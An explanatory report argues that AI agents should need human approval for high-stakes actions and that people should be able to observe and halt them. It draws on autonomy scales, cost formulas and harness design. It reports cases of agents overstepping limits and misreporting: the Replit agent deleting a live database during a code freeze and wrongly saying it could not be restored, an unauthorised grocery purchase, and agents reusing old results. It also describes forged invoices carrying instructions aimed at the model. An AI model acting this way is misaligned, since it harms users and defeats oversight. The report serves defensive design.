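# Human approval by default for high-stakes AI actions, and AI systems that people can observe and switch off

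## The design principle and the argument for it

Human approval by default is a design principle for AI agents, software that can send email, move money or delete records on a person's behalf. A person must approve any action that could do serious and lasting harm before the software carries it out, unless someone has deliberately chosen another arrangement. People must also be able to watch the software at work and switch it off. Singapore's government put a version of the approval rule into national guidance in January 2026, but much of the argument for the principle is older than AI agents and comes from work on undersea robots, aircraft and weapons.

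### An agent that pays the bills

An AI agent is an AI model that uses connected software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe agents as compound systems. The term fits because a language model alone only produces text, while ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions and can refuse them. A tool call is a request in the model's output for the harness to do something, such as open a file or send a message.

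Suppose a small company has a bookkeeping agent with tools for reading invoices, drafting payments and releasing them. The office manager types "pay this month's suppliers". The model produces a tool call to read the first invoice, and the harness fetches the file and returns its text. The model then produces a call to draft a payment of £4,200, and the harness creates the draft at the bank. Anyone in the office could still delete the draft, and nothing would have happened outside the company. The model next produces a call to release the payment, and once the harness executes it, the money is in somebody else's account.

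The harness can include an approval step, which holds that call until someone or something allows it. The company could instead remove the release tool, which is safer but less useful. Feng and colleagues distinguish these two measures. Removing a tool reduces what they call the agent's agency, its capacity to act. Making the agent wait for a person, as the approval principle does, reduces its autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without user involvement. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

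### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how much people are involved in their actions. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can select targets and fire under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without human input.

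With a human in the loop, the bookkeeping agent can't send a payment until the office manager approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent sends payments while she watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the agent sends payments without her supervision, and she learns about them afterward from the bank statement.

The labels "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" fit single actions better than whole systems. One agent might read invoices unsupervised, draft payments while a manager watches, and release them only with her approval. Businesses tend to blur this distinction. Babak Hodjat of the IT company Cognizant told the trade publication TechTarget that his firm is moving from agents that need a person to sign off on every transaction towards "human-on-the-loop" agents, which act alone but can flag an unusual transaction for a person to review. But if a flagged transaction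 has to wait for the person's answer, the person is in the loop for that transaction.

A human on the loop can also provide very little oversight. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with an operator, if the supervision was limited enough. It quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were a mere rubber stamp.

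"Human in the loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found technology executives using it even for people who check an AI system's finished work, which is too late to stop an action such as a payment. This report uses the phrase only in the authorising sense, where an action does not happen until a person approves it.

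### Scales of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and computers. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person. Two neighbouring levels in the middle matter most here. At the lower one, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At the higher one, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. So if the person is away and doesn't respond, the computer acts only at the higher level.

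A single scale does not show that a system can be more automated at some stages of its work than at others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and proposed that designers could automate each stage to a different degree. The bookkeeping agent with an approval step on payments, for example, reads, matches and drafts with almost no help, then waits before carrying out the payment. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The office manager who used to type payments now judges payments she did not type, which takes a different skill.

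Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user. Applied to the bookkeeping agent, their five levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens with the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager runs the process. The agent helps when she calls on it, and carries out its own suggestions only if she approves them. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager and the agent share the plan and the work. She can edit its drafts or take over at any point. |
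| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs a signature on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the bills. She can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and nothing else. |

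(Readers who meet these words elsewhere should check whose role they describe. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, also reproduces an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI system, and not the user, is the "consultant".)

The two schemes also differ on what determines an agent's autonomy. Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to increase as AI systems become more capable. Feng and colleagues argue that the developer chooses it, and can make a very capable agent wait for permission before each action or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple job. Human approval by default only makes sense if Feng and colleagues are right, at least for now, because there would be no default to set if capable agents could not be made to wait. Some corporate practice already follows their approach. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme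 for grading the agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls as the level rises.

The approver level, as Feng and colleagues describe it, leaves two gaps. They allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so the approver need not be a person. In their worked example, before the task begins, the user can list which actions need approval, but they do not say what should happen if she lists nothing.

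### The principle, stated exactly

The principle fills both gaps:

> An AI agent does not take a high-stakes action until an authorised person has approved it, unless someone entitled to decide has deliberately chosen another arrangement. Authorised people can always tell what the agent is doing and why, halt it, and keep it halted.

A high-stakes action is one that, if unwanted, would cause large harm that is hard to undo. Releasing a payment to a new supplier is probably high-stakes, while reading an invoice is not. A default applies unless the user changes it, so a manager who never opens the settings page gets an agent that asks for approval before paying a new supplier.

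The principle includes the word "deliberately" because it allows exceptions. The manager may decide that payments under £200 to suppliers the company has paid before can go out unreviewed. In some settings, waiting for a person would defeat the purpose. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had never heard anyone argue against using AI to intercept incoming missiles, where there is no time to spare. Whoever builds such a system has made a choice and can answer for it, but clicking "accept all" during installation is not obviously a deliberate choice.

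Observability is how well people can tell from a system's records and signals what it is doing and why, and an off switch is any means for an authorised person to halt the system and keep it halted. The two belong together. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls review and intervention inseparable, since a person who sees something going wrong has to be able to react. He also distinguishes intervention from emergency shutdown, because an intervention is temporary and lets the process resume. The manager intervenes when she holds back one odd payment and lets the rest of the run continue, and she uses the off switch when she no longer trusts the run.

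The principle keeps high-stakes actions at or below the approver level on Feng and colleagues' scale, and it requires the observer's log and off switch at every level.

Official guidance now supports this principle too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. Fintech News Singapore lists making payments as one such action. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

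Some rules require approval for many more actions. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires explicit user consent before any tool call, although according to its text the protocol cannot enforce this. Read literally, the rule would require the bookkeeping agent to ask permission to open each invoice. Human approval by default covers only high-stakes actions, so its supporters can consistently think that asking about everything is a mistake.

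### The argument

The case for the principle rests on six premises.

1. Some actions are costly and hard to undo.
2. AI agents sometimes take actions that nobody authorised.
3. A person who reviews proposed actions catches a useful share of the unwanted ones.
4. Most users keep the default setting.
5. When review fails, people who can see the system and stop it can limit the loss.
6. The protection is worth its cost in speed and in the product's appeal.

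If all six hold, developers should ship agents that wait for a person before high-stakes actions, and that people can observe and switch off.

Mitchell and colleagues explain why it isn't enough to test an agent thoroughly and then let it run. Agents appeal to people because nobody has to specify their steps, but this also means nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions they might take. Testing long sequences is also too expensive for most of the organisations that use agents. Some failures are mundane, such as a model calling a real tool with the wrong values. In the bookkeeping case, that could mean paying £42,000 on an invoice for £4,200. The invoice could also be a forgery whose text contains instructions aimed at the model.

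Together, the premises about harm, error and competent review show only that an approval step does some good. A developer could accept all three and still ship the step switched off, as an option for careful customers to find. The premise about users keeping the default rules this out.

A little arithmetic shows how the other premises pull against each other. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is unwanted, *L* the loss if it goes through, *r* the share of unwanted actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Leaving aside good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, review pays for itself when

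*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

As an invented example, suppose one payment in 2,000 is wrong, a wrong payment loses £8,000, and the manager catches half of them. Each review then saves £2 on average. If a review takes her thirty seconds and her time costs £30 an hour, it costs 25p. If she reviewed drafts instead, with the same error and catch rates, and a bad draft cost £8 to fix, each review would still cost 25p but would save only a fifth of a penny. This is why the principle covers only high-stakes actions.

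If her attention slips and she catches only one wrong payment in twenty, the saving falls to 20p per payment reviewed, and the review no longer pays for itself. The break-even catch rate is about 6 per cent, so a "useful share" can be quite small when the stakes are high. Better agents also weaken the case for review. If only one payment in 40,000 were wrong, even a perfect reviewer would save just 20p per review, and she would have to keep her attention for larger payments.

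### Which premises people dispute

Almost everyone agrees that some actions are damaging and hard to undo, and that agents sometimes act without authority. People disagree about which actions are damaging and hard to undo, and about how often agents act without authority.

The premise about reviewers draws the most criticism. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reviewers also develop approval fatigue, a loss of attention from being asked to approve many routine actions. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for their approver level, and add that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to win approval for risky actions.

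Ou goes further and claims that, once fatigue sets in, requiring a person to approve every call is no safer than requiring no approval. He cites Feng and colleagues, who made the narrower claim that the risks are similar for an agent that can earn revenue alone and one that needs a simple approval from its user to do so. Their comparison applies when the user approves, so it doesn't show how often a careful user would refuse.

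Another objection is that even an attentive reviewer may be no better than the machine. Axios noted that talk of humans in the loop assumes people make better decisions, and quoted Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, saying that "not all humans are trustworthy". Feng and colleagues accept that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, involving her may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Some developers conclude that an automated check should replace human approval for at least some actions.

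The second premise, about cost, is harder to argue about because the costs and benefits fall on different people. The developer loses a sale if the product seems slow, while the customer loses the money if a payment goes wrong. Herrmann wants people to be able to step in, but he warns against designs that keep users permanently suspicious, because the extra checking adds to their workload and makes the combined system of people and machines perform worse. He describes AI products as built to minimise what their users have to do, and each approval step works against that aim.

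The premises about defaults and about stopping the system are less disputed, but stopping has a limit. An off switch can make up for a failed review when harm builds up over many actions, but it does much less when a single action causes all the harm. If the bookkeeping agent is paying fifty forged invoices, switching it off after the third prevents the other forty-seven payments, but if it has already sent one large payment to a fraudster, switching it off a minute later does not recover the money.

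## Which actions are high-stakes enough to need approval

The definition of a high-stakes action is enough to classify easy cases, such as releasing a payment or reading an invoice. But the harness has to classify every tool call the model makes, including calls with harmless-sounding names, so someone has to turn the definition into specific questions that can be answered for each call.

### Five tests

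For Operator, its early web-browsing agent, OpenAI ranked actions by their potential harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the result. In the *Operator System Card*'s example, searching for shoes needs no safeguard, but completing the purchase does, because buying the wrong pair would inconvenience and frustrate the user.

Harm and reversibility are a good start, but "harm" is doing a lot of work there. It helps to split the judgement into five tests:

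1. Can someone undo the action, and at what cost?
2. What is its reach, meaning how many systems, records or people does it affect?
3. Does it affect people who did not agree to it?
4. Did the user authorise this action, or only the general goal?
5. Is the agent's reading of the request uncertain?

The tests for undoing, reach and third parties concern how bad an unwanted action would be, while those for authorisation and interpretation concern how likely the action is to be unwanted. An action can fail on likelihood alone. AARP recalls that Operator "went rogue" in early 2025 and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist. The loss was small and buying groceries is ordinary for a shopping agent, but the purchase made news because Fowler had not authorised it.

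### Cases that defeat a single test

Suppose a programmer's agent uploads code to a repository, an online store for a software project. Only the address in the command differs between a private repository and a public one. In a private repository, a few colleagues can see the code, and the programmer can delete it an hour later without harm. If the repository is public, strangers can copy the code within minutes, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Somebody then has to replace any password in the code. A rule that treats all uploads the same gets one of these cases wrong. A rule about public repositories does better, but some companies automatically release to their customers whatever arrives in a particular private repository, so a private upload can also reach a great many people.

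Reversibility is a good test of which email actions need approval, but it isn't enough on its own. An unsent draft harms nobody, whereas the sender can't reliably recall a sent message. That is also true of routine replies such as "Thanks, see you Tuesday", so a harness that used only this test would stop the agent before it sent any of them.

A $20 payment to a known supplier passes all five tests, so a harness that judges each payment separately will let through a thousand of them, totaling $20,000. The harness therefore has to measure reach as a running total, which requires a record of what the agent has already done.

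The hardest case may be a request like "clean up my branches" from a programmer to an AI agent. A branch is a parallel version of a software project, where someone can work without disturbing the main version. The programmer here probably wants the agent to delete branches whose changes are already in the main version, which loses nothing of value. But a branch that nobody has touched for a month could be abandoned, belong to a colleague, or hold the only copy of somebody's work. The programmer authorised deletion but didn't say which branches to delete, so the agent has to guess.

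OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that destructive actions can be particularly common when an agent cleans up or reverts files in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing. OpenAI tested models on long, difficult tasks of this kind, in which the agent had to undo its own changes and leave the user's alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work, up from 0.18 for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI chose hard cases, so ordinary clean-ups should go better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) also describes GPT-5.5's successor as significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. Still, 0.57 is too low to justify letting an agent decide for itself what "clean up" allows it to delete.

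### What OpenAI's agents have to confirm

The simplest way to apply the tests is to apply them once, in advance, and write down the answers as a list. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop, contained such a list in June 2026. It had three levels:

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
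| Ask immediately before acting | Deleting data; changing who has access to an account; sending or posting anything on the user's behalf; confirming a financial transaction; installing newly downloaded software; unsubscribing from notifications |
| Go ahead if the user's first instruction explicitly allowed it | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading files; renaming files; sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

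Passwords, one-time codes and API keys (the credentials that programs use to identify themselves) count as sensitive data. The agent may enter them only with the user's specific approval. OpenAI treats typing them into a form as sharing them, which is sensible because a web page can capture text before anyone presses "submit". Only the user can give permission, so the agent should disregard any claim in a web page or email that the user has approved the action.

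OpenAI also measures how often its models ask when they should. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91.0 per cent across all relevant actions for ChatGPT agent, the product that followed Operator, and OpenAI thinks flaws in the test made that figure too low. For critical actions the rates were much higher: 100 per cent for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, and 99.9 per cent for high-stakes messages. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on financial transactions, 0.98 on high-stakes messages and 0.94 on confirmations in general. (The tests may have changed in between, so the fall from 99.9 to 98 per cent may mean nothing.)

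These are good numbers, but they measure only whether the model requests approval, not whether the user then notices a mistake. And 0.98 still means that one high-stakes message in fifty goes out unapproved if the model's judgement is the only safeguard.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, even with the user's approval. In tests the agent refused 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the older Operator o3. The agent followed this stricter rule less reliably than the rule to ask before making a purchase.

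An agent can also ask for approval too often. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it classed as a form of deception. The AI Agent Index's independent entry on *ChatGPT Agent* records that the user must step in for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart. If the agent has only asked for feedback, it can sometimes continue without a reply. This resembles the level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale at which silence counts as consent.

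### Lists, detailed rules and tiers

Users can learn a fixed list, and developers can test a model against it, which is how OpenAI measured its confirmation rates. But an action's type is only a rough guide to its stakes. Under OpenAI's list, the agent needs fresh approval to unsubscribe from a newsletter, yet it can upload a file without asking again if the original instruction called for it. That file could be the company's payroll. OpenAI's separate rule on sensitive data should catch that if the agent recognises the file as payroll.

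*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the stakes of an action are harder to judge when an agent uses a mouse and keyboard. Almost everything such an agent does is a click, and a click that looks trivial can confirm a destructive operation. A typed command is usually easier to inspect afterwards, but a single command may act on a whole set of files or machines. The paper also points out that two sets of possible actions can look equally powerful but differ greatly in reach and in how easily someone can reverse the results.

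A rule can instead depend on the details of an action. In a later version of its guide, OpenAI gives developers the example of an agent that fills in a form for a visitor badge. The surrounding code lets the agent type "Mira" into the name field and click the button that creates the badge, and blocks everything else. For the bookkeeping agent, a comparable rule might allow payments under $200 to existing suppliers whose bank details have not changed, up to $1,000 a day. Such rules can distinguish a private repository from a public one, and one payment from a thousand, but someone has to write them and anticipate which details matter, such as a change in bank details.

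Users may not be the best people to write such rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what data a personal assistant should share, and with whom. People often granted too much or too little. Their choices depended heavily on the context, though each person was fairly consistent within a context and often agreed with other participants. The study covered only data sharing, so it provides little direct evidence about payments or deletions, but it suggests that a developer could ship sensible detailed rules as a starting point, and that asking each user to write their own from scratch would go badly.

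Risk tiers are a compromise between a list and many detailed rules. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, combines fixed facts about an action, such as what it does and to which resource, with details of the particular request, such as the time of day or a recent burst of similar requests. As a baseline, the agent can read without approval, needs one reviewer for low-risk changes, and needs stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. Stricter approval can mean several reviewers or a confirmation over a separate channel.

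AWS says that ordinary, predictable code should make the final decision on an action's tier. A language model that reads a forged invoice to judge its risk may follow instructions hidden in it. AWS also allows a reviewer to approve a pattern of actions once, so that later actions matching it can proceed, as long as the pattern is narrow and someone can revoke the approval. It rules out approvals such as "all future payments", which remove people from the decision entirely.

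Even so, two of AWS's baseline choices look wrong for the approval principle. Asking a reviewer to approve every low-risk change would have the office manager approving drafts again. Letting an agent read anything without asking assumes that reading is harmless, but OpenAI counts even opening a web page as sharing private data if the page's address contains that data.

The European Union's AI Act has a "high-risk" category, but it is of limited help in deciding which actions need approval. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the category depends on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for one of eight areas, such as the administration of justice. Many agents fall outside both groups. A bookkeeping agent probably does, even though it can send $50,000 to the wrong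 account.

### The expected-cost rule

Lists, rules and tiers all need someone to decide which actions require approval. An old and fairly simple way to think about that decision starts from a program for scheduling meetings.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or fill in an appointment for her to check.

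Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it would be for the user. If *q* is the probability that she wants the action, then the expected utility of acting is

*q* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(act, unwanted).

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, so each option is a straight line when plotted against *q*. The program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current value of *q*. Acting is the best option when the user certainly wants the action and the worst when she certainly doesn't. Asking usually ranks between the other two options in both cases. The program should therefore do nothing when *q* is below a lower threshold, act when it is above a higher one, and ask when it is between them.

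The rule for when review pays for itself is a simplification built on this. The chance that the action is unwanted, *p*, is 1 − *q*, while *L*, *r* and *c* are the loss, the catch rate and the cost of asking, as before. Let *V* be the value of the action when it is wanted. Then

value of acting = (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L*

value of asking = (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* − *c*.

Subtract the first line from the second and *V* disappears. Asking is better whenever

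*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

The model in Horvitz's paper has no catch rate *r* or other separate term for a user who answers wrongly. LookOut asked people about their own wishes, but someone reviewing a payment can easily be wrong about whether the invoice is genuine.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent proposes a $50,000 payment that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The office manager catches half of the wrong payments, and asking her costs 50 cents of her time. Asking saves 0.001 × $50,000 × 0.5 = $25 on average. For reading an invoice, where the worst plausible loss is $10, asking with the same odds saves 0.001 × $10 × 0.5 = $0.005, so the 50-cent cost is 100 times the saving.

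The rule also determines how confident an agent must be to act without asking. For the $50,000 payment, *p* must be below 1 in 50,000, while for the invoice it only has to be below 1 in 10.

The five tests help estimate *L* and *p*. *L* is larger for actions that nobody can undo and for those with a long reach. It should also include third parties' losses, since an agent that emails a customer list to the wrong person may do little harm to the company and a great deal to the customers. Doubts about what the user authorised or meant increase *p*, which is why an agent may need to ask a question before acting on "clean up my branches", even though most individual deletions would do little harm.

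*V* matters again when the choice is between asking and not acting at all. Even with a reviewer, the $50,000 payment carries an expected loss of $25 from mistakes she misses, plus 50 cents for asking. If having the agent make the payment is worth less than about $25.50 to the company, the agent shouldn't propose it. A developer that makes its agent refuse account transfers has, in effect, made a judgement like this for all its users. Horvitz pointed out that designers can set a threshold directly without calculating anything, but that any threshold implies some view of the costs and benefits.

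### When the numbers are wrong

The $25 figure looks precise, and it depends on guesses.

The size of payment worth asking about depends on the catch rate, *r*. When *r* is one half, asking is worthwhile for payments above $1,000. If *r* falls to one in twenty, the threshold rises to $10,000, and asking about payments between $1,000 and $10,000 wastes the manager's time. The $50,000 payment is still worth asking about, and would be unless *r* fell below 1 per cent.

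Worse, *r* probably depends on where the line is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent makes ten payments of $50,000 and 400 payments of $1,500 each month. If the manager reviews only the large ones, she saves $245 after the cost of her time. If her catch rate stayed the same, she should review the small ones too, because each review would save 25 cents more than it costs, bringing the total to $345. But if going through 410 requests makes her careless and her catch rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the total drops to $15. Reviewing the small payments then loses money, and she misses more of the errors in the large ones. Applying the rule to each action separately doesn't reveal this, so someone has to measure *r* at the volume of requests that people face.

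An unknown *L* is harder to handle. Suppose the agent wants to delete an old folder. The folder is almost certainly junk that would cost $10 to lose, but there is a small chance that it holds records worth $1 million. With the same error rate and catch rate as before, asking saves about $5 if that chance is 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 1,000, asking saves roughly 50 cents, which is about what asking costs. If it is 1 in 10,000, asking saves about 5 cents and isn't worth it. Nobody can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance by looking at a folder name, so the formula's result depends on the user's initial guess.

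In that situation the undo test is more useful than the formula. Whoever runs the agent can have it move the folder to an archive for 30 days, which caps *L* without anyone having to estimate it. Horvitz similarly recommended that programs unsure of what the user wants should do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week and left the rest to her.

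*p* can also mislead, because an error rate of 1 in 1,000 on past payments is little guide to how the agent will handle an invoice that a fraudster wrote to fool it. A rule that counts dollars will also understate losses that could ruin a company. For a company with $60,000 in the bank, losing $50,000 is much more than a thousand times as bad as losing $50. Horvitz's version can account for this because it uses utilities instead of money, but someone then has to decide what utility to assign to bankruptcy.

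### Prescriptions and payments

Medicine and banking had to decide which actions need approval long before AI agents existed, and both use standing rules rather than reassessing the stakes each time.

In the United States, people can buy ordinary ibuprofen without anyone's approval. A doctor has to prescribe a drug such as diazepam, which is in Schedule IV under federal law, but one prescription can cover up to five refills within six months. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, which allows no refills, so the patient needs a new prescription each time. These are risk tiers with limits on standing approval, much like the ones AWS recommends for agents. The schedule stands in for *L*, which no doctor could estimate for every patient. A pharmacist who fills the prescription also checks details the schedule doesn't cover, such as the dose and the patient's other medicines.

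European payment rules address the risk that many small payments add up to a large one. Under a regulation that the European Commission adopted in November 2017, a customer paying online normally has to prove her identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code on her phone. Her bank may skip this check for payments of up to €30, but must ask again once the payments since the last full check pass €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. A customer making a run of €20 payments would therefore face the check again well before the tenth. The bank may also skip the check for payees on her list of trusted recipients, but adding a payee to the list requires the full check, so she has to choose the exception deliberately.

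The comparison is limited because the bank's check mainly establishes that the right person is paying. If a forged invoice has fooled that person, she will pass the check and the bank will send the money.

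## How an approval step works, and why an instruction is not one

Deciding that a payment needs approval doesn't stop the payment. The harness can hold the tool call until a person answers, or the developer can write "ask before you pay anyone" in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. As long as the model does, the office manager can't tell which of these she has, because either way a question appears on her screen and the agent waits for her reply.

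### From tool call to payment

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's model produces a call to release £4,200 to a supplier. The harness has to catch the call before it reaches the bank. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes one way to do this. Just before a tool runs, the toolkit checks that tool's approval rule, which can be a plain "always" or a short piece of code that checks details such as the amount. If the rule requires approval and the toolkit has no stored decision, it blocks the tool, records a pending request and pauses the agent, all without relying on the model to comply.

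The check also has to be in the right place. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that some automatic checks run only for the first or last agent in a chain, and advises putting checks next to the tool that has the outside effect. If the bookkeeping agent passes payments to a second agent, a check on the first agent's input will miss them.

Next, the harness saves the agent's state, including the work so far and the pending call. If the manager is away, the run can resume hours later without keeping a program open. Resuming can cause problems, though. In an older guide from LangChain, which makes another agent toolkit, resuming repeats the whole step that contained the pause. If that step began by emailing the supplier that payment was on its way, the supplier gets the email twice. The company may also have updated the agent during the wait, so OpenAI suggests storing a version number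 with the saved state and resuming with the matching code.

The manager then needs to see what she is approving. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, its approval window shows the full command with its arguments, the folder it will run in and the agent that requested it. For a payment, the equivalent details are the amount, the account number and the invoice. If the window showed only "release payment?", she could not notice an extra zero in the amount.

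That list leaves out the expected effect. A command to empty a folder looks the same whether the folder holds three files or 30,000, so a good approval step also works out the consequences and shows them. The payment request could add that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, which the manager would want to know but probably wouldn't think to look up.

Some requests need an approval step that lets the user change the details. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* uses the example of an employee who asks an agent to book three days off. With a simple confirmation, she can only accept or reject the request. With a form, she notices that her leave starts on a Sunday and corrects the date before submitting. But the agent checked her leave balance before she saw the form, so if she changes three days to 100, the company's leave system has to catch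 the error.

After approval, the harness checks that nothing has changed. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command, its arguments and its folder, and refuses to run the command if any of these differ. It also refuses if someone has edited the script that the command runs, though OpenClaw calls this file check "best-effort". When it can't identify a single file to tie the approval to, it doesn't offer the approval.

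Checking that the command matches the one approved isn't always enough. Suppose the payment call identifies the supplier by a customer number, and the harness looks up the bank details only when it releases the money. If a fraudster changes those details after the manager approves the payment but before the harness sends it, the call stays the same but the money goes to the wrong person. To prevent this, the approval has to cover the account number itself.

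Finally, the harness carries out the stored call, not a new one from the model, and records who approved it and what happened. A sample program from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps a simple version of this record by logging the name of whoever approved an expense claim.

If the manager refuses, the harness has to tell the model so. Otherwise the model may repeat the request or report that the payment went out. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent that can't run a command may also present the results of an earlier run as new, so the software tells the agent that no output exists and blocks it from reusing the old results.

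Many approval windows also let the user turn off further requests. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer mark a tool as approved for the rest of the run. This is harmless for a tool that looks up the weather, but with the payment tool, approving a £4,200 payment to one supplier would also approve every later payment in the run. That is close to the "all future payments" approval that AWS rules out.

### When nobody answers

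The manager might be ill, or her phone might be off. OpenClaw has three settings for a request that can't reach anyone: block the command, allow it only if it is on a list of permitted commands, or allow it regardless. It blocks the command by default. It also treats a request that times out as refused.

LangChain instead saves the state and waits indefinitely. Nothing happens without an answer, but approving an old request can be dangerous. If the manager gives up waiting for the agent and pays the supplier by hand, then finds and approves the request three weeks later, the supplier gets paid twice. An expiry date helps, and Cloudflare's sample program waits seven days, but for a payment the harness should also check that the invoice is still unpaid.

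Treating silence as refusal can delay a payment, and the supplier might charge a late fee. For some actions, such as renewing the company's insurance an hour before it lapses, waiting could do more harm than a mistake would. The company can plan for those by naming a second approver or authorising the renewal in advance, so that a person still makes the decision and the harness doesn't go ahead just because nobody responded.

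### Telling the model to ask

An instruction to ask first is text in the model's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can work from at one time, alongside the invoices, emails and record of earlier steps. The instruction makes an unapproved payment less likely, but if the model produces the payment call anyway and the harness has no approval step, the payment goes out.

An instruction to get approval can fail in several ways. Another instruction may contradict it, or a forged invoice may include a false statement that the manager has already approved the payment. Software may also remove the instruction to save space. None of these would get a call past an approval step in the harness, because the harness checks for a stored decision from an authorised person and ignores the invoice's contents.

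Models usually follow such instructions. But even at GPT-5.5's rate of 98 per cent for high-stakes messages, an agent sending 50 of them would have about a 64 per cent chance of sending at least one without asking, if failures were independent. They may not be, which would be worse for the user, because a model that has lost the instruction may take every later action without asking.

Instructions are still useful. A harness stops only the calls that its rules describe, while a model may recognise from a file's contents that it is about to upload the payroll. A model can also ask what "clean up my branches" means before it proposes anything. But a company shouldn't rely on an instruction to prevent an action that must not happen even once.

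### Replit's code freeze

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it and had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing should change in the live system. According to his posts about the test, as Fortune reported them, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

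When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation, had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and had broken an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval. The claim about panic deserves little weight, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it himself.

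If Lemkin's account is right, the freeze, whatever form it took, left the agent able to delete production data. Production is the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to the development copy where programmers try things out.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, so that an agent working on the development copy would no longer be using live data. It also improved its system for restoring earlier versions. It started work on a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting their code at risk, which is closer to what Lemkin had wanted from his freeze.

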